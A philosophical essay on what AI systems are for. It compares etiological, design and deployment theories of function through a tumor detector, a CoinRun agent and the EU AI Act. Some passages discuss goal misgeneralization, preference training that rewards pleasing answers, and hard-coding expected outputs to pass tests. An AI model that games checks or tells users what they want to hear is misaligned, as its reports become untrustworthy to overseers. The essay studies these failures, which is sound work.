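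Text written by people who deal with tumors can supply the relations, much as most of us know about uranium only from what others tell us, but the selection history is harder to supply. In an early version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière conceded that it was unclear whether models undergo the relevant kind of selection, and appealed to Shea for the view that learning may be enough. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they say that a state can be selected "through evolution, learning, or training". Their argument is therefore only as strong as the case for counting feedback as selection when there is no population.

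Their argument about next-token prediction starts from the fact that people can describe one state of the world in many ways. A network could memorize thousands of sentences about a positive scan, or it could have an internal state that tracks whether the scan was positive and use it to predict all of them. Tracking the scan result takes far fewer parameters, so training should favor it.

The main evidence comes from a small model called Othello-GPT. Researchers trained it on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained separate classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Later experimenters changed the activity representing one square from "yours" to "mine", and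 the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

These interventions show that the state has a causal role in the finished model. They don't directly show why training produced it, since a by-product of some other useful state could also affect the output. But the historical claim is plausible here, because a state that improves predictions of legal moves lowers the loss, and gradient descent adjusts the model to lower the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the claim only for limited domains, because most text lacks the strict rules that determine which moves are legal in a game.

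Patrick Butlin argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that pure language models perform only linguistic tasks, and that this limits what they can represent. In response to a similar worry, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can be a means to predicting words, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise distinguish the proximate function of predicting tokens from the ultimate functions that a model fulfills by predicting them. Butlin seems right that pure language models perform only linguistic tasks, but this doesn't settle what the parts of a model have to track to perform them.

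Other recent authors doubt that selection explains grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that reference to the world is the kind of grounding that matters here but argues that the problem remains unsolved. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a model's connection to the world would have to come from the traces that human reference leaves in language, which training can turn into stable numerical relations. On that view, the structure of the text matters more than why a particular state survived training.

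### A texture and a ruler

Suppose a company trains a detector on 1,000 scans, half of which radiologists have labeled as showing a tumor. Tumors usually have a rough texture. Radiologists also tend to put a ruler in the picture when they have found something worth measuring. The texture matches the label in 90% of the scans and the ruler in 95%, and the errors of the two clues are independent.

| | Ruler agrees with label | Ruler disagrees |
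| --- | --- | --- |
| Texture agrees with label | 855 | 45 |
| Texture disagrees | 95 | 5 |

A detector that uses only the texture makes 100 mistakes, and one that uses only the ruler makes 50. Using both doesn't reduce the number of mistakes below 50. The clues conflict in 140 scans, and the ruler is right in 95 of those, so the best policy is to go with the ruler every time.

But training usually reduces a finer measure than the number of mistakes. A common one is the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the program assigned to the correct label. If the detector uses only the ruler, it does best by being 95% confident every time, and its average loss is about 0.20. If it also uses the texture, it can be 99.4% confident when the clues agree and 68% confident when they conflict, which lowers the loss to about 0.12. Gradient descent will therefore tend to give weight to both clues,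 in a ratio of roughly 2.9 for the ruler to 2.2 for the texture. The texture weights thus reduce the detector's loss without changing its number of mistakes. On an etiological theory, whether they have a function at all depends on which measure the engineers chose.

It is unclear what training selected the detector to detect. "Rulers" is one possible answer, since the ruler has the most influence. The problem resembles an old objection to theories that base content on function. Cappelen and Dever recount Jerry Fodor's version, in which a frog snaps at flies. If all the flies around it, and only the flies, are small, dark, flying things, then nothing in the frog's biology seems to favor "fly" over "small, dark, flying thing" as what the frog represents.

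We can learn slightly more from the training history than from the frog's, because the ruler and the label didn't match in 50 scans. In those scans, responding to the ruler increased the error, so training lowered the detector's weight. The weight ended up large only because the ruler usually matched the label, so the detector was selected for responding to rulers only as a means to something else.

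The same reasoning counts against saying that the detector was selected for finding tumors. If a radiologist overlooked a tumor when labeling a scan, the detector's error went up when it found the tumor and down when it missed it too. Training always rewarded agreement with the label. SmartCredit, too, was selected for matching the verdicts of human assessors, which isn't the same as predicting who will repay a loan. An etiological theorist can reply that the company used the radiologists' labels because they usually indicate tumors, but this explanation again relies on the intentions of the people who set up the training.

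A hospital that never puts rulers in its images then buys the detector, and it misses many tumors. If its function is to respond to rulers, it is working correctly, because the images contain none. If its function is to find tumors, it fails, but it may not be malfunctioning. Its past successes mostly involved images with rulers, so on a historical standard the hospital's images fall outside normal conditions. Neither reading makes the detector defective, though the hospital will think it is.

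Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about determinacy as misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific theories that explain how systems work. This is a reasonable reply if the aim is explanation, since an engineer who knows the two weights can predict everything this detector will do without asking what it is "really" detecting. But if we also use functions to judge when a system has gone wrong, the reply is poor, because the same output can be correct under one candidate function and wrong under another. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly "alien" and don't match human concepts. A state that combines rulers and texture in the ratio of 2.9 to 2.2 would be a modest example.

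Cappelen and Dever suggest that an AI system's purpose could come from its designers' intentions or from whatever promotes the system's own "survival", in some sense that suits software. It could also belong to the combination of people and AI rather than to either alone. The detector is for detecting tumors if its purpose comes from its designers' intentions, but for detecting whatever kept its weights in place, including rulers, if its purpose comes from survival. The hospital's radiologists and the detector together are presumably for diagnosing patients, and a radiologist who knows about the rulers could correct for them. Cappelen and Dever don't choose among these options, but they propose preferring the kind of purpose that would give the people who interpret the system the most knowledge.

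### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known 2022 experiment had the same structure as the ruler example, except that the misleading clue was perfectly reliable during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents ignored the coin less often if the researchers had also moved it in a small share of the training levels.

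Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carry over to the new levels but its apparent goal turns out to be wrong. On an etiological theory, however, running right was for getting the coin, since touching the coin earned the reward and training preserved running right because it led there. An agent that runs past the coin is therefore failing at its function in conditions unlike those of its past successes. Saying that the agent's goal was to reach the right-hand end describes a disposition, which the test revealed but which the history of reward doesn't single out.

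Butlin's *Machine learning, functions and goals* concludes that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals in this sense and that supervised learning, which uses labels, doesn't. Both produce systems that respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, so that a system comes to exploit the effects of what it does now on what it encounters later. If Butlin is right, the CoinRun agent can have a goal that departs from its function, while the ruler detector has no goals and can only have learned to respond to the wrong feature.

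Coelho Mollo and Millière have recently brought robots into this debate. They point to "vision language action" models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language, the robot's bodily states and records of its movements. They hold that training preserves some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot produce the right results in its surroundings. The system's connection to the world then no longer depends entirely on labels. But a robot that has only seen cups on tables may still have learned to reach for tables rather than for cups.

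### From predicting text to passing tests

Companies train current language models in several stages, each with a different measure of success. In the first and longest, the model scores well by giving a high probability to whatever token comes next in a human text. If the text repeats the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, the model scores well by predicting the myth. Its function at this stage is to continue a text as its author did, and to track the world in whatever ways help it do that.

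In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the procedure makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their most confident argument on this stage. They imagine judges who rank answers only by how much truth they contain. Training on these rankings would favor internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states would persist because they carry information about the world. Success would then depend on the world as well as the text. A model that still says false things can have this function, just as a deaf ear still has the function of hearing.

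The judges in this example are idealized. Real judges can only reward what seems true to them, so the problem with the radiologists' labels applies here too. Goldstein and Levinstein offer, as an initial reason for skepticism, that this stage trains models to tell people what they want to hear, with no direct pressure toward truth. Suppose that judges prefer the true answer in 90% of pairs and the more confident answer in 95%. Confidence then has the same role as the ruler, and we can't infer from the rankings alone that the model was selected for truthfulness.

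In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a computer judges the model's work by running its code against tests or comparing its final answer with a known solution. This removes the judges' preference for confident answers, but the reward still goes to passing the check. Code that merely listed the expected outputs would pass as well as code that solved the problem, and a check that gives no credit for admitting ignorance favors guessing. This stage also adds a new kind of function. The early steps of a long solution get no score of their own, so they survive only because they lead to an answer that passes. Their function is to reach that answer, just as the function of running right was to reach the coin.

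These later functions do not necessarily replace the earlier ones. The training method in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example includes a constraint that keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, so that it stays fluent. Later training therefore preserves much of what earlier training produced. For example, a state that makes verbs agree with their subjects helped to predict text and still helps to produce answers that people prefer, so it keeps its function whether the whole history counts or only the recent part.

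Other states change function during training. Suppose a model has an internal state that becomes active when a sentence is heading toward a popular myth. The first stage of training kept this state because it helped the model reproduce the myth. Preference training might then reuse it as a warning that leads the model to correct the myth instead. If the whole history counts, the state now has two functions that can't both be fulfilled in the same answer. If only recent history counts, it has just the second, which seems the better description. The recent-history view has more trouble with a state that helped to predict the layout of old web forums and has made no difference to any training score since. An unused organ is a burden to an animal, so selection tends to shrink it over the generations. The forum state may remain unchanged through all the later stages, and it is hard to say when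 it lost its function.

For the model's answers as a whole, the later function seems to replace the earlier one wherever later training penalized the earlier behavior. Otherwise a chatbot that repeats the myth about the brain would be fulfilling one of its functions. But later training may not reach every topic. Coelho Mollo and Millière say their argument holds at least in the domains where preference training emphasized accuracy. A chatbot could then have the function of telling the truth about medicine, where the judges checked its answers carefully, but only the function of continuing text plausibly when somebody asks about the history of a small village. The person asking can't know this and wants a true answer in both cases. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* avoids the split by holding that a chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function whatever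 its training rewarded.

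## Do the intentions of designers, deployers and users decide what a system is for?

On the simplest design account, an artifact is for whatever its designers intended it to do. The company also intends the tumor detector to bring in license income, so a defender of the account has to explain why that isn't part of what the detector is for. One answer is that the company intends the program to flag tumors, while selling licenses is something the company intends to do with the program.

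Simion and Kelp's design functions fit this pattern and come with a standard of proper functioning. A knife functions properly by design if it works the way its designer intended.

Simion and Kelp's standard concerns how a system works, but designers also intend a result. The detector's engineers want it to mark tumors, and they plan for it to do so by evening out a scan's brightness, scoring the scan and comparing the score with a threshold. Suppose a copying error makes one copy skip the brightness step, but the hospital's scanner produces such even images that the copy still marks the same tumors as every other copy would. By that standard, the copy doesn't count as functioning properly by design, although the designers are getting the result they wanted.

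The simple account makes functions very easy to create. If somebody sincerely intends an ordinary spreadsheet to detect tumors, the spreadsheet becomes a tumor detector that doesn't work. On this account, what designers tell other people also makes no difference to a system's function. An engineer could write a tumor detector and always pass it off as a screen saver. The program would still be for detecting tumors, even though nobody else could find that out.

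### Use plans and justified beliefs

Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *The ICE-function theory*, add conditions that deal with both problems. ICE stands for the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories of function, and their theory takes one element from each. It starts from the use plan, a series of actions, some involving the artifact, by which a person can reach a goal. The detector's use plan might be to load a patient's scan, wait for the outlines, examine each outlined region and order a biopsy of any that look suspicious. Designers make the objects, and they also devise use plans and communicate them to users. In *Produced to Use* (2009), Houkes and Vermaas argue that use plans are more basic than functions to what an artifact is.

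In simplified form, a person is justified in ascribing the function F to an artifact, relative to a use plan and some body of evidence, if:

- (I) the person believes that the artifact has the capacity to do F, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of this capacity;
- (C) the person can justify these beliefs with the evidence; and
- (E) the people who developed the plan intentionally selected the artifact for this capacity and communicated the plan to others.

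A radiologist meets the first condition if she believes that the detector can flag tumors and that this ability is part of why her screening plan finds cancers early. A doctor who runs the detector only to calm a nervous patient, without believing that it can find anything, doesn't meet the condition. Houkes and Vermaas treat placebos in the same way.

The second condition requires good reasons, which for most users will be the makers' testimony or published test results. It excludes the honesty program, however firmly employers believe in it, as Houkes and Vermaas exclude an old horseshoe that supposedly brings luck.

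The third condition is "evolutionist" because it refers to a history of selection, though that history can be as short as one design decision. Their example of a capacity that fails it is a light switch's ability to ignite an accidental gas spill. We may be quite sure that switches can do this, but nobody selected them for it. The detector's ability to produce heat fails for the same reason. The first tumor detector's ability to flag tumors passes, as long as its engineers chose it for that ability and explained to somebody how to use it.

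The technician who tested a monitor with the detector's outlines also met the first two conditions. He had good reason to believe that the outlines were bright enough, and he chose the program because of that. But he kept the trick to himself. If he had sent other hospitals a write-up, he would have met the third condition too, and testing monitors would have become a function of the detector relative to his plan. This is a sensible result for a practice that spreads. However, the detector would then have one function relative to the company's plan and another relative to the technician's, and nothing in the three conditions makes the company's plan more important.

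The conditions also concern what a person can justifiably say, which depends on that person's evidence. Suppose the detector's published trial was fraudulent. A radiologist who has read only the published report can justifiably ascribe the function of flagging tumors to the program, but an engineer who has seen the real results can't. Houkes and Vermaas accept this dependence. In a later paper they describe function talk as a way for people to highlight some of a thing's many capacities. That may be a good account of how engineers talk, but a hospital that asks whether its detector is defective wants to know about the detector itself, not what people can justifiably say about it.

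Broken copies raise a related difficulty. A radiologist who hasn't noticed that her copy's file is corrupted still believes it can flag tumors, so she can still ascribe that function to it. The technician who finds the corruption loses that belief and no longer meets the first condition, although she is the one person in a position to call the copy a malfunctioning tumor detector. Houkes and Vermaas point out that a car with an empty gas tank still has the capacity to drive. Similarly, a copy on a server that has lost power can still have the capacity to flag tumors, but a copy with damaged parameters has lost it. One could repair the theory by letting the technician refer to the capacity the copy had when the hospital installed it, or to the capacity intact copies have now. Either repair would judge the copy by a standard other than what anyone now believes about it.

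### Detectors that follow a bad plan

Simion and Kelp's objection to relying on designers' intentions starts from Katherine Hawley's theory that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A program can't literally make commitments, but one could try to extend the theory by treating the program's design as its commitments. Simion and Kelp test this idea on two cancer-diagnosing programs. The first program's design leaves it unable to recognize the most common tumors. The second's design also includes a line that makes the program crash whenever it encounters one.

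Suppose that 80 of every 100 tumors are of the common kind. The first program outlines at most 20 tumors and reports the other 80 scans as clear. The second outlines the same 20 and crashes on the other 80. Both do exactly what their designs specify. If a program's commitments came only from its design, both would therefore be as trustworthy as a detector that finds all 100 tumors, which Simion and Kelp think is plainly wrong.

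Hawley can explain why someone should have made a commitment they didn't make. Taking on a role can commit a person to making further commitments, as joining a hospital does for a new doctor. Perhaps being a cancer diagnostic AI likewise commits a program to having an adequate design. Simion and Kelp answer that if commitments come from designs, this one has to come from the design of the general kind "cancer diagnostic AI", and general kinds have no design. They conclude that the standard comes from the history of the kind, and that this etiological standard overrides the program's design when the two conflict.

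The first program is less of a problem for design accounts than they suggest. Its designers presumably wanted it to find common tumors and made a mistake in planning how. If its function is the result they intended, rather than the method they specified, the program fails by their own standard, and there is no need to appeal to history.

That reply doesn't work if the designers of the program that crashes wanted it to crash, perhaps because the company hopes to sell hospitals a second product for common tumors. The program then satisfies every intention behind it. Under the ICE theory, strictly applied, what the company told its customers doesn't help a hospital either. If the manual says that the program outlines any tumor, the hospital has good reason to believe in a capacity that the program lacks. But the theory's third condition requires that the designers really selected the program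 for that capacity, and these designers only pretended to. The theory would support the hospital only if it counted the selection that designers claim to have made.

(The example has an odd feature. To crash only when it meets a common tumor, the program must somehow respond to common tumors. A radiologist who worked this out could treat each crash as a warning, and she could teach the trick to her colleagues. The program would then be quite a good detector of common tumors relative to her plan, contrary to everything its designers intended.)

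The company would be harder to criticize if it stated on the first page of the manual that the program finds only rare tumors, and a clinic bought it to run alongside another program that finds the common ones. Neither the company nor the clinic would then intend the program to find common tumors. If its kind is "cancer diagnostic AI", Simion and Kelp's view implies that it still malfunctions, which seems wrong for a specialized tool that does its job. They could assign it to a narrower kind, but they would then need to explain why the company's announcement can change the kind when a secret design decision can't. The obvious explanation is that the announcement changes what buyers can reasonably expect.

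Simion and Kelp's argument shows that the designers' plan can't be the only source of the standard. It is less successful against intentions in general, because it leaves out the hospital, which installed the program to find tumors, including common ones. The hospital's purpose would explain why a program that can't detect common tumors is a bad one, without any appeal to the history of cancer diagnostic AI. But a hospital could also install the program to detect honesty. If buyers' purposes count, we need some limit on which ones do, and the requirement of justified belief is a reasonable candidate.

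### One model, several purposes

Most of the detector's users want it to do what its designers intended. This is less often true of a general-purpose model, because one company trains it, other businesses build products on it and the public uses those products for all sorts of purposes. Ferrario notes that some theorists derive an artifact's function from its designers' intentions and others from its users' practices and goals. These two approaches can easily give conflicting answers for a general-purpose model.

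Suppose a developer offers a model for almost any task with text or images, but its terms forbid medical diagnosis. A hospital uses the model to run a chatbot that explains appointment letters in plain language. A patient sends the chatbot a photograph of a mole and asks whether it is cancer.

| Whose intention counts | What the chatbot is for | If it diagnoses the mole correctly | If it refuses |
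| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Most tasks, but not diagnosis | It breaks the developer's limit | It works properly |
| Hospital | Explaining appointment letters | It goes beyond its job | It works properly |
| Patient | Finding out whether the mole is cancer | It works properly | It fails |

One way to settle the conflict is to treat the developer's intention as an intention to delegate. The developer intended businesses to choose tasks for the model within certain limits, even though it didn't have appointment letters in mind. The hospital intended patients to choose which letters to ask about. Each party's intention counts only within the limits set by the party before it, so the chatbot isn't for diagnosing moles. A design account can then explain how a model acquires specific functions that its designers never thought of.

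Delegation gives a less convincing answer when a business ignores the developer's limits. Suppose the hospital breaches the developer's terms by advertising the chatbot as a skin cancer checker, and thousands of patients rely on it. Under delegation, the chatbot still isn't for checking skin. A patient whose melanoma it missed would find this absurd, but the developer could fairly say that it never offered the model for this purpose and shouldn't have to answer for the result. They may both be right if the hospital's product has a function that the developer's model lacks.

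*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* allows for all of these intentions. On its definition, an AI system has a deployment function to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. The chatbot therefore has the functions in all three rows of the table. But if a single use is enough, then for one afternoon the tumor detector also had the function of testing monitors, and the distinction between proper and accidental functions disappears. Requiring an established use would avoid this result, but the definition would then have to specify how established the use must be.

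### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

Legislators have to resolve such conflicts, because somebody has to be responsible for a system that causes harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the provider initially determines a system's intended purpose. The provider is roughly the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation.

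So under the Act, the evidence of the provider's intention is the public record and the technical file. If the company with the crashing detector promises in its brochure that the program outlines any tumor, it can't easily defend itself by revealing that it privately intended something else. Leaving a purpose out of the instructions also doesn't exclude it if the company advertises it, because the definition covers both instructions and advertisements.

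Many of the Act's strictest rules depend on this purpose. They apply to "high-risk" systems, and one of the lists used to identify these systems consists largely of intended uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or selecting job applicants. Two copies of the same program can therefore fall under different rules because their providers offer them for different uses.

The provider's purpose is only part of the standard. Article 8 requires high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements in light of both their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a provider can't make poor performance acceptable by planning for it. The state of the art plays part of the role that the history of a kind plays in Simion and Kelp's account, because it lets a regulator compare a badly planned product with what other products have achieved. Providers also have to consider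 "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that they could predict from ordinary human behavior.

The Act treats general-purpose models differently, because their providers may have no particular use in mind. It defines such a model mainly by what it can do: the model displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other systems. Its provider must keep technical documentation and meet other duties, whether or not anyone uses the model for something high-risk. Further duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which also depends on its capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Intentions still play a small part, since the documentation must describe the tasks that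 the provider intends the model to perform.

The Act defines a deployer as a person or organization that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. The hospital is therefore a deployer, but the patient with the mole is not. Article 25 covers what happens when a deployer gives a system a new purpose. For example, an employer might take a general-purpose chatbot that a company sells for office writing and set it up to rank job applicants.

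1. The chatbot wasn't high-risk when the employer bought it, because its provider intended it for office writing.
2. The employer changes its intended purpose to the selection of applicants, which is on the high-risk list.
3. The employer now counts as the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties.
4. The original company no longer counts as the provider of that particular system, but it has to cooperate and supply necessary information. It escapes this duty if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

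If the employer had set up the chatbot to write birthday poems instead, Article 25 would not have shifted any responsibility, because writing birthday poems isn't a high-risk use. The Act doesn't address whether the chatbot would then be for writing poems, because nothing in the law depends on it.

Under the Act, "intended purpose" depends on the provider, so a deployer can change it only by becoming the provider. That makes sense if the aim is to ensure that every high-risk use has a responsible party. But as a theory of function it has a gap, because a system's legal purpose follows from the allocation of duties, while Simion and Kelp want the duties to follow from the function. The Act is a good model of how to choose between conflicting intentions for a practical reason, but a different reason could justify a different choice.

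### Parts that nobody designed

Engineers have intentions about parts as well as whole systems, and *The physical connection* applies the ICE theory to the components of artifacts. The people who use a component are usually other designers, who build it into something larger. On this theory, the detector's brightness step has a function because an engineer believed, with good reason, that it would make tumors easier to separate from healthy tissue, chose it for that purpose and explained it to the rest of the team.

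Nobody did any of this for the weight that responds to rough texture. Training set its value, and the engineers may not know that the detector uses texture. They have no belief about the weight that could satisfy the first condition, so there is no belief for the evidence to justify under the second. They also didn't select the weight for a capacity they had never noticed. Hurshman reaches a similar conclusion in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Hurshman argues that components of opaque neural networks lack functions derived from intentions because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

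If Hurshman is right, a design account can explain what the detector is for but not what most of its components are for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies that intentions can give a component a function indirectly. A component has the deployment function F if it contributes to the deployment function of the whole system by doing F. The texture weight can therefore have a function even if nobody knows it exists, provided that somebody intends the detector to flag tumors and the weight helps it do so.

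The main example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because its minerals form tiny plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures. Yet it seems natural to say that the minerals had the function of forming the plates, because that is how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted. The texture weight would likewise have the function of responding to rough tissue, because that is how it helps the detector flag tumors.

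The example shows that builders can benefit from a mechanism they don't understand, but it less clearly shows that the mechanism is for something. Hurshman could say that the concrete was for withstanding the sea and that the plates merely explain how it did so. Saying that the plates are for resisting fractures would add nothing to that explanation unless it implied that the minerals ought to form plates.

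A second argument comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers attribute representations to a network's parts so that they can predict its failures, correct bad behavior and build models that serve people better. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, these aims mostly concern how a model performs the tasks we use it for now, and have little to do with its history. A theory that bases the parts' functions on present use therefore suits this research better than one that bases them on training.

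The detector that learned to rely on rulers supports this argument up to a point. An engineer who found the large ruler weight in the finished network could predict that the detector would perform poorly at a hospital without rulers, even if she knew nothing about its training.

But the same detector shows how much the proposed functions depend on where people use it. At the hospital without rulers, the ruler weight contributes nothing and so has no function. At a hospital where radiologists place rulers beside suspicious tissue, the weight makes the flags more accurate, so it seems to have the function of responding to rulers. Even there, its contribution is doubtful, because a radiologist who has put down a ruler has already found something. Whether the weight has a function depends on whether the hospital wants correct flags or wants to find tumors that people have missed, and the hospital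 may never have considered the difference.

It is also unclear what counts as a component. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the obvious parts of a network, such as its neurons and parameters, often don't correspond neatly to meaningful roles. One neuron might respond a little to texture, a little to rulers and a little to the edge of the image. The deployment account can assign functions to whatever units researchers find more useful, including patterns spread over many neurons. But two ways of dividing up the network might both explain its behavior fairly well, and the hospital's intention to find tumors gives no reason to prefer either one. The questions in a Danish research program called *Functions and Representations in AI Systems* include how a system's tasks relate to the functions of its parts, and what role designers' and users' intentions play in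 that relation.

### When a part fails or the user changes

Any contribution to any capacity can count as a causal-role function, so a part that stops contributing has only changed its role rather than malfunctioned. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* claims to avoid this problem. It argues that because a deployed system is supposed to behave in a certain way, a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning.

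This works well for occasional errors. Suppose an internal state of the detector usually tracks whether tissue is rough, which helps the detector flag tumors. When a blurred scan makes smooth tissue look rough, the state is inaccurate for that scan, but its function is still to track roughness because of how it usually helps the detector.

Permanent failure is harder to explain. If a component has a function only because it contributes to the system's task, then it loses the function when it stops contributing, and without a function it can't malfunction. The theory has to rely on the word "characteristic" to avoid this problem. This can work for a single corrupted copy of the detector, since the damaged part is supposed to do what the same part does in intact copies, or what it did last week. Comparing the part with its own past behavior brings some history back into the theory, though only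 a history of use and not of training.

But suppose that in every copy of version 3, a cluster of neurons that might have tracked the edges of tumors has never responded to anything useful. The cluster has no characteristic contribution, so it isn't malfunctioning, even if the detector misses tumors because nothing tracks their edges. That may be the correct result. If an engineer had written an edge-finding step and made a mistake in it, we could identify the faulty part from what the engineer intended. In a trained network, we may be able to say only that the system lacks something it needs.

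A change of user can also change a system's deployment function without changing the system itself. If the hospital stops using the detector for diagnosis and starts using it to teach students what tumors look like, the detector immediately acquires a teaching function, even if a second hospital still uses an identical copy for diagnosis. Similarly, one of two identical rooms can be an office and the other a bedroom.

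This looks like more of a problem for a system's parts, because *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* uses the parts' functions to determine what they represent. In the earlier example, a language model has an internal state that becomes active before a popular myth. A teacher who asks for accurate answers benefits because the state helps the model correct the myth, and a novelist writing a gullible character benefits because the state helps the model produce it. If the state's content changed with every user, interpretability researchers could hardly learn anything general about the model. But in both cases the state helps by tracking whether something is a popular myth, so its function can stay the same while the purpose it serves changes. Its content would vary only if different users relied on it to track different things.

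The more serious problem is that some users have bad purposes. On the deployment account, a swindler who uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails gives it the function of writing them. If the chatbot refuses, it fails at that function, and whatever part of the network usually helps it write persuasively fails to contribute. The company that deployed the chatbot would say it is working perfectly. A theory of representation is compatible with both descriptions, because it only needs to explain what the system's parts are doing for a given user. Someone who wants functions to determine how the system ought to behave can't accept both, and would need a reason to disregard the swindler's intention beyond the fact that fraud is wrong.

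## Can a system have a function it was never selected, designed or used for?

On Ohlhorst's proposal, an AI system very well suited to classifying minerals could have that function even if nobody ever thinks of using it that way. No past success supports this *counterfactual function*, and no designer, deployer or user intends it.

Ohlhorst devotes only three sentences to counterfactual functions. He says that they are an alternative to etiological and design functions, that they may be purely dispositional, and that the mineral system's aptitude would be an epistemic virtue even if nobody ever drew on it. He doesn't specify how well a system has to perform, in what conditions, or which tasks are eligible. Two older, more detailed theories also define function without reference to a system's history, but neither clearly supports his verdict on the mineral system.

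### What a part contributes to a whole

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejects the assumption that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. He thinks this works only for artifacts, where the function reveals somebody's reason for putting the thing there. He imagines a stone that fell from a collapsing building onto a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there. People mistake it for part of an ancient sundial, and the locals have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Indicating the time may well be the stone's function by now, but it isn't why the stone is there.

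For Cummins, functions in science explain how a system manages to do what it does. An assembly line can turn out a product because each worker can do one task and the tasks follow each other in a certain order. A worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whatever we cite when we explain what the whole line can do. In Cummins's definition, the function of *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis *A* of *s*'s capacity to do *G*, if and only if:

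1. *x* is capable of doing *F* in *s*; and
2. *A* accounts appropriately and adequately for *s*'s capacity to do *G*, partly by appealing to *x*'s capacity to do *F* in *s*.

Let *x* be the tumor detector's brightness step and *s* the whole detector. *F* is evening out the brightness of a scan, *G* is flagging tumors, and *A* is the engineers' explanation of how the detector gets from a scan to an outline. The step can make the brightness even, and the explanation relies on this, so evening out the brightness is the step's function, regardless of who wrote the step or why.

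On Cummins's account, something has the function of pumping only if it can pump and belongs to a system whose abilities we explain by citing the pumping. Something may therefore be able to pump although it never works as a pump and pumping isn't its function. For the same reason, an organism has a function only as part of something larger, such as a hive or an ecosystem.

On this theory, the mineral classifier has the function of classifying minerals only if it already belongs to a larger system that can do something because of the classifier. Its parts can have functions even if it doesn't. Suppose one component responds to shiny surfaces, which helps to explain why the network can tell galena, a shiny lead ore, from basalt. The network has this ability whether or not anybody uses it. The component can therefore have the function of responding to shine, even if it came about by accident.

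### Prospects of survival

In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) start from the fact that most bees never use their stings. The function of a sting seems to refer to a future event, stinging, but often that event never happens. They solve this by treating the function as a propensity that exists now. On their definition, as reported in *A Modal Theory of Function* (Nanay 2010), a trait has a function when it gives a creature a propensity that enhances its survival in its natural habitat. Teeth that would chew food well can give an animal this propensity even if it dies before its first solid meal.

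Bigelow and Pargetter want to be able to say that a trait evolved *because* it served some function. An etiological theorist can't easily say this, since on that theory the trait had no function until selection had favored it. They also object that the etiological theory makes functions depend too much on contingent facts, since it implies that hearts would not have had the biological function of pumping blood if the theory of natural selection had been false. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) defends the etiological theory by arguing that the propensity account doesn't address the explanatory problem etiological theories were meant to solve. This seems right about present propensities, since the good prospects of today's hearts can't explain why there are hearts now, although those of earlier hearts can.

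Programs don't survive in the biologist's sense, but companies keep some and delete others. A propensity theorist could say that a tumor detector has the function of flagging tumors if its ability to flag them makes hospitals likely to keep it. A prototype could then have this function on its first day. But the mineral classifier's ability doesn't make its owners more likely to keep the program, because they don't know about the ability. The ability would help if a mining company owned the program, but we have no reason to call a mining company its natural habitat.

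### Why leave history out?

Theories like these can assign functions to first prototypes and exact duplicates, which are difficult cases for etiological accounts. They also let us investigate a system's function without knowing its history. Cummins notes that brains have no designers, and that archaeologists dig up devices whose designers nobody can identify. Likewise, an engineer who finds an unlabeled model on an old server can test it without knowing who trained it, by showing it 1,000 photographs of minerals and counting the correct answers. If it gets 920 right, its accuracy on photographs of that sort is probably within about two percentage points of 92%.

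It is also easier for a machine than for a person to have an ability without the history that usually produces it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, contrast the fragility of a vase with abilities such as playing chess. A vase is fragile because of its structure, without any practice. People acquire an ability by producing rough versions of the behavior and correcting them in response to feedback, and they get worse if they stop practicing.

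Kasirzadeh and McGeer group classical rule-based programs with the vase, because programmers supply the rules and experience doesn't change them. They call the abilities of systems trained by reinforcement learning "blended". These systems acquire abilities through feedback, as people do, but keep them without continual practice, and engineers can copy a whole ability to another machine at once.

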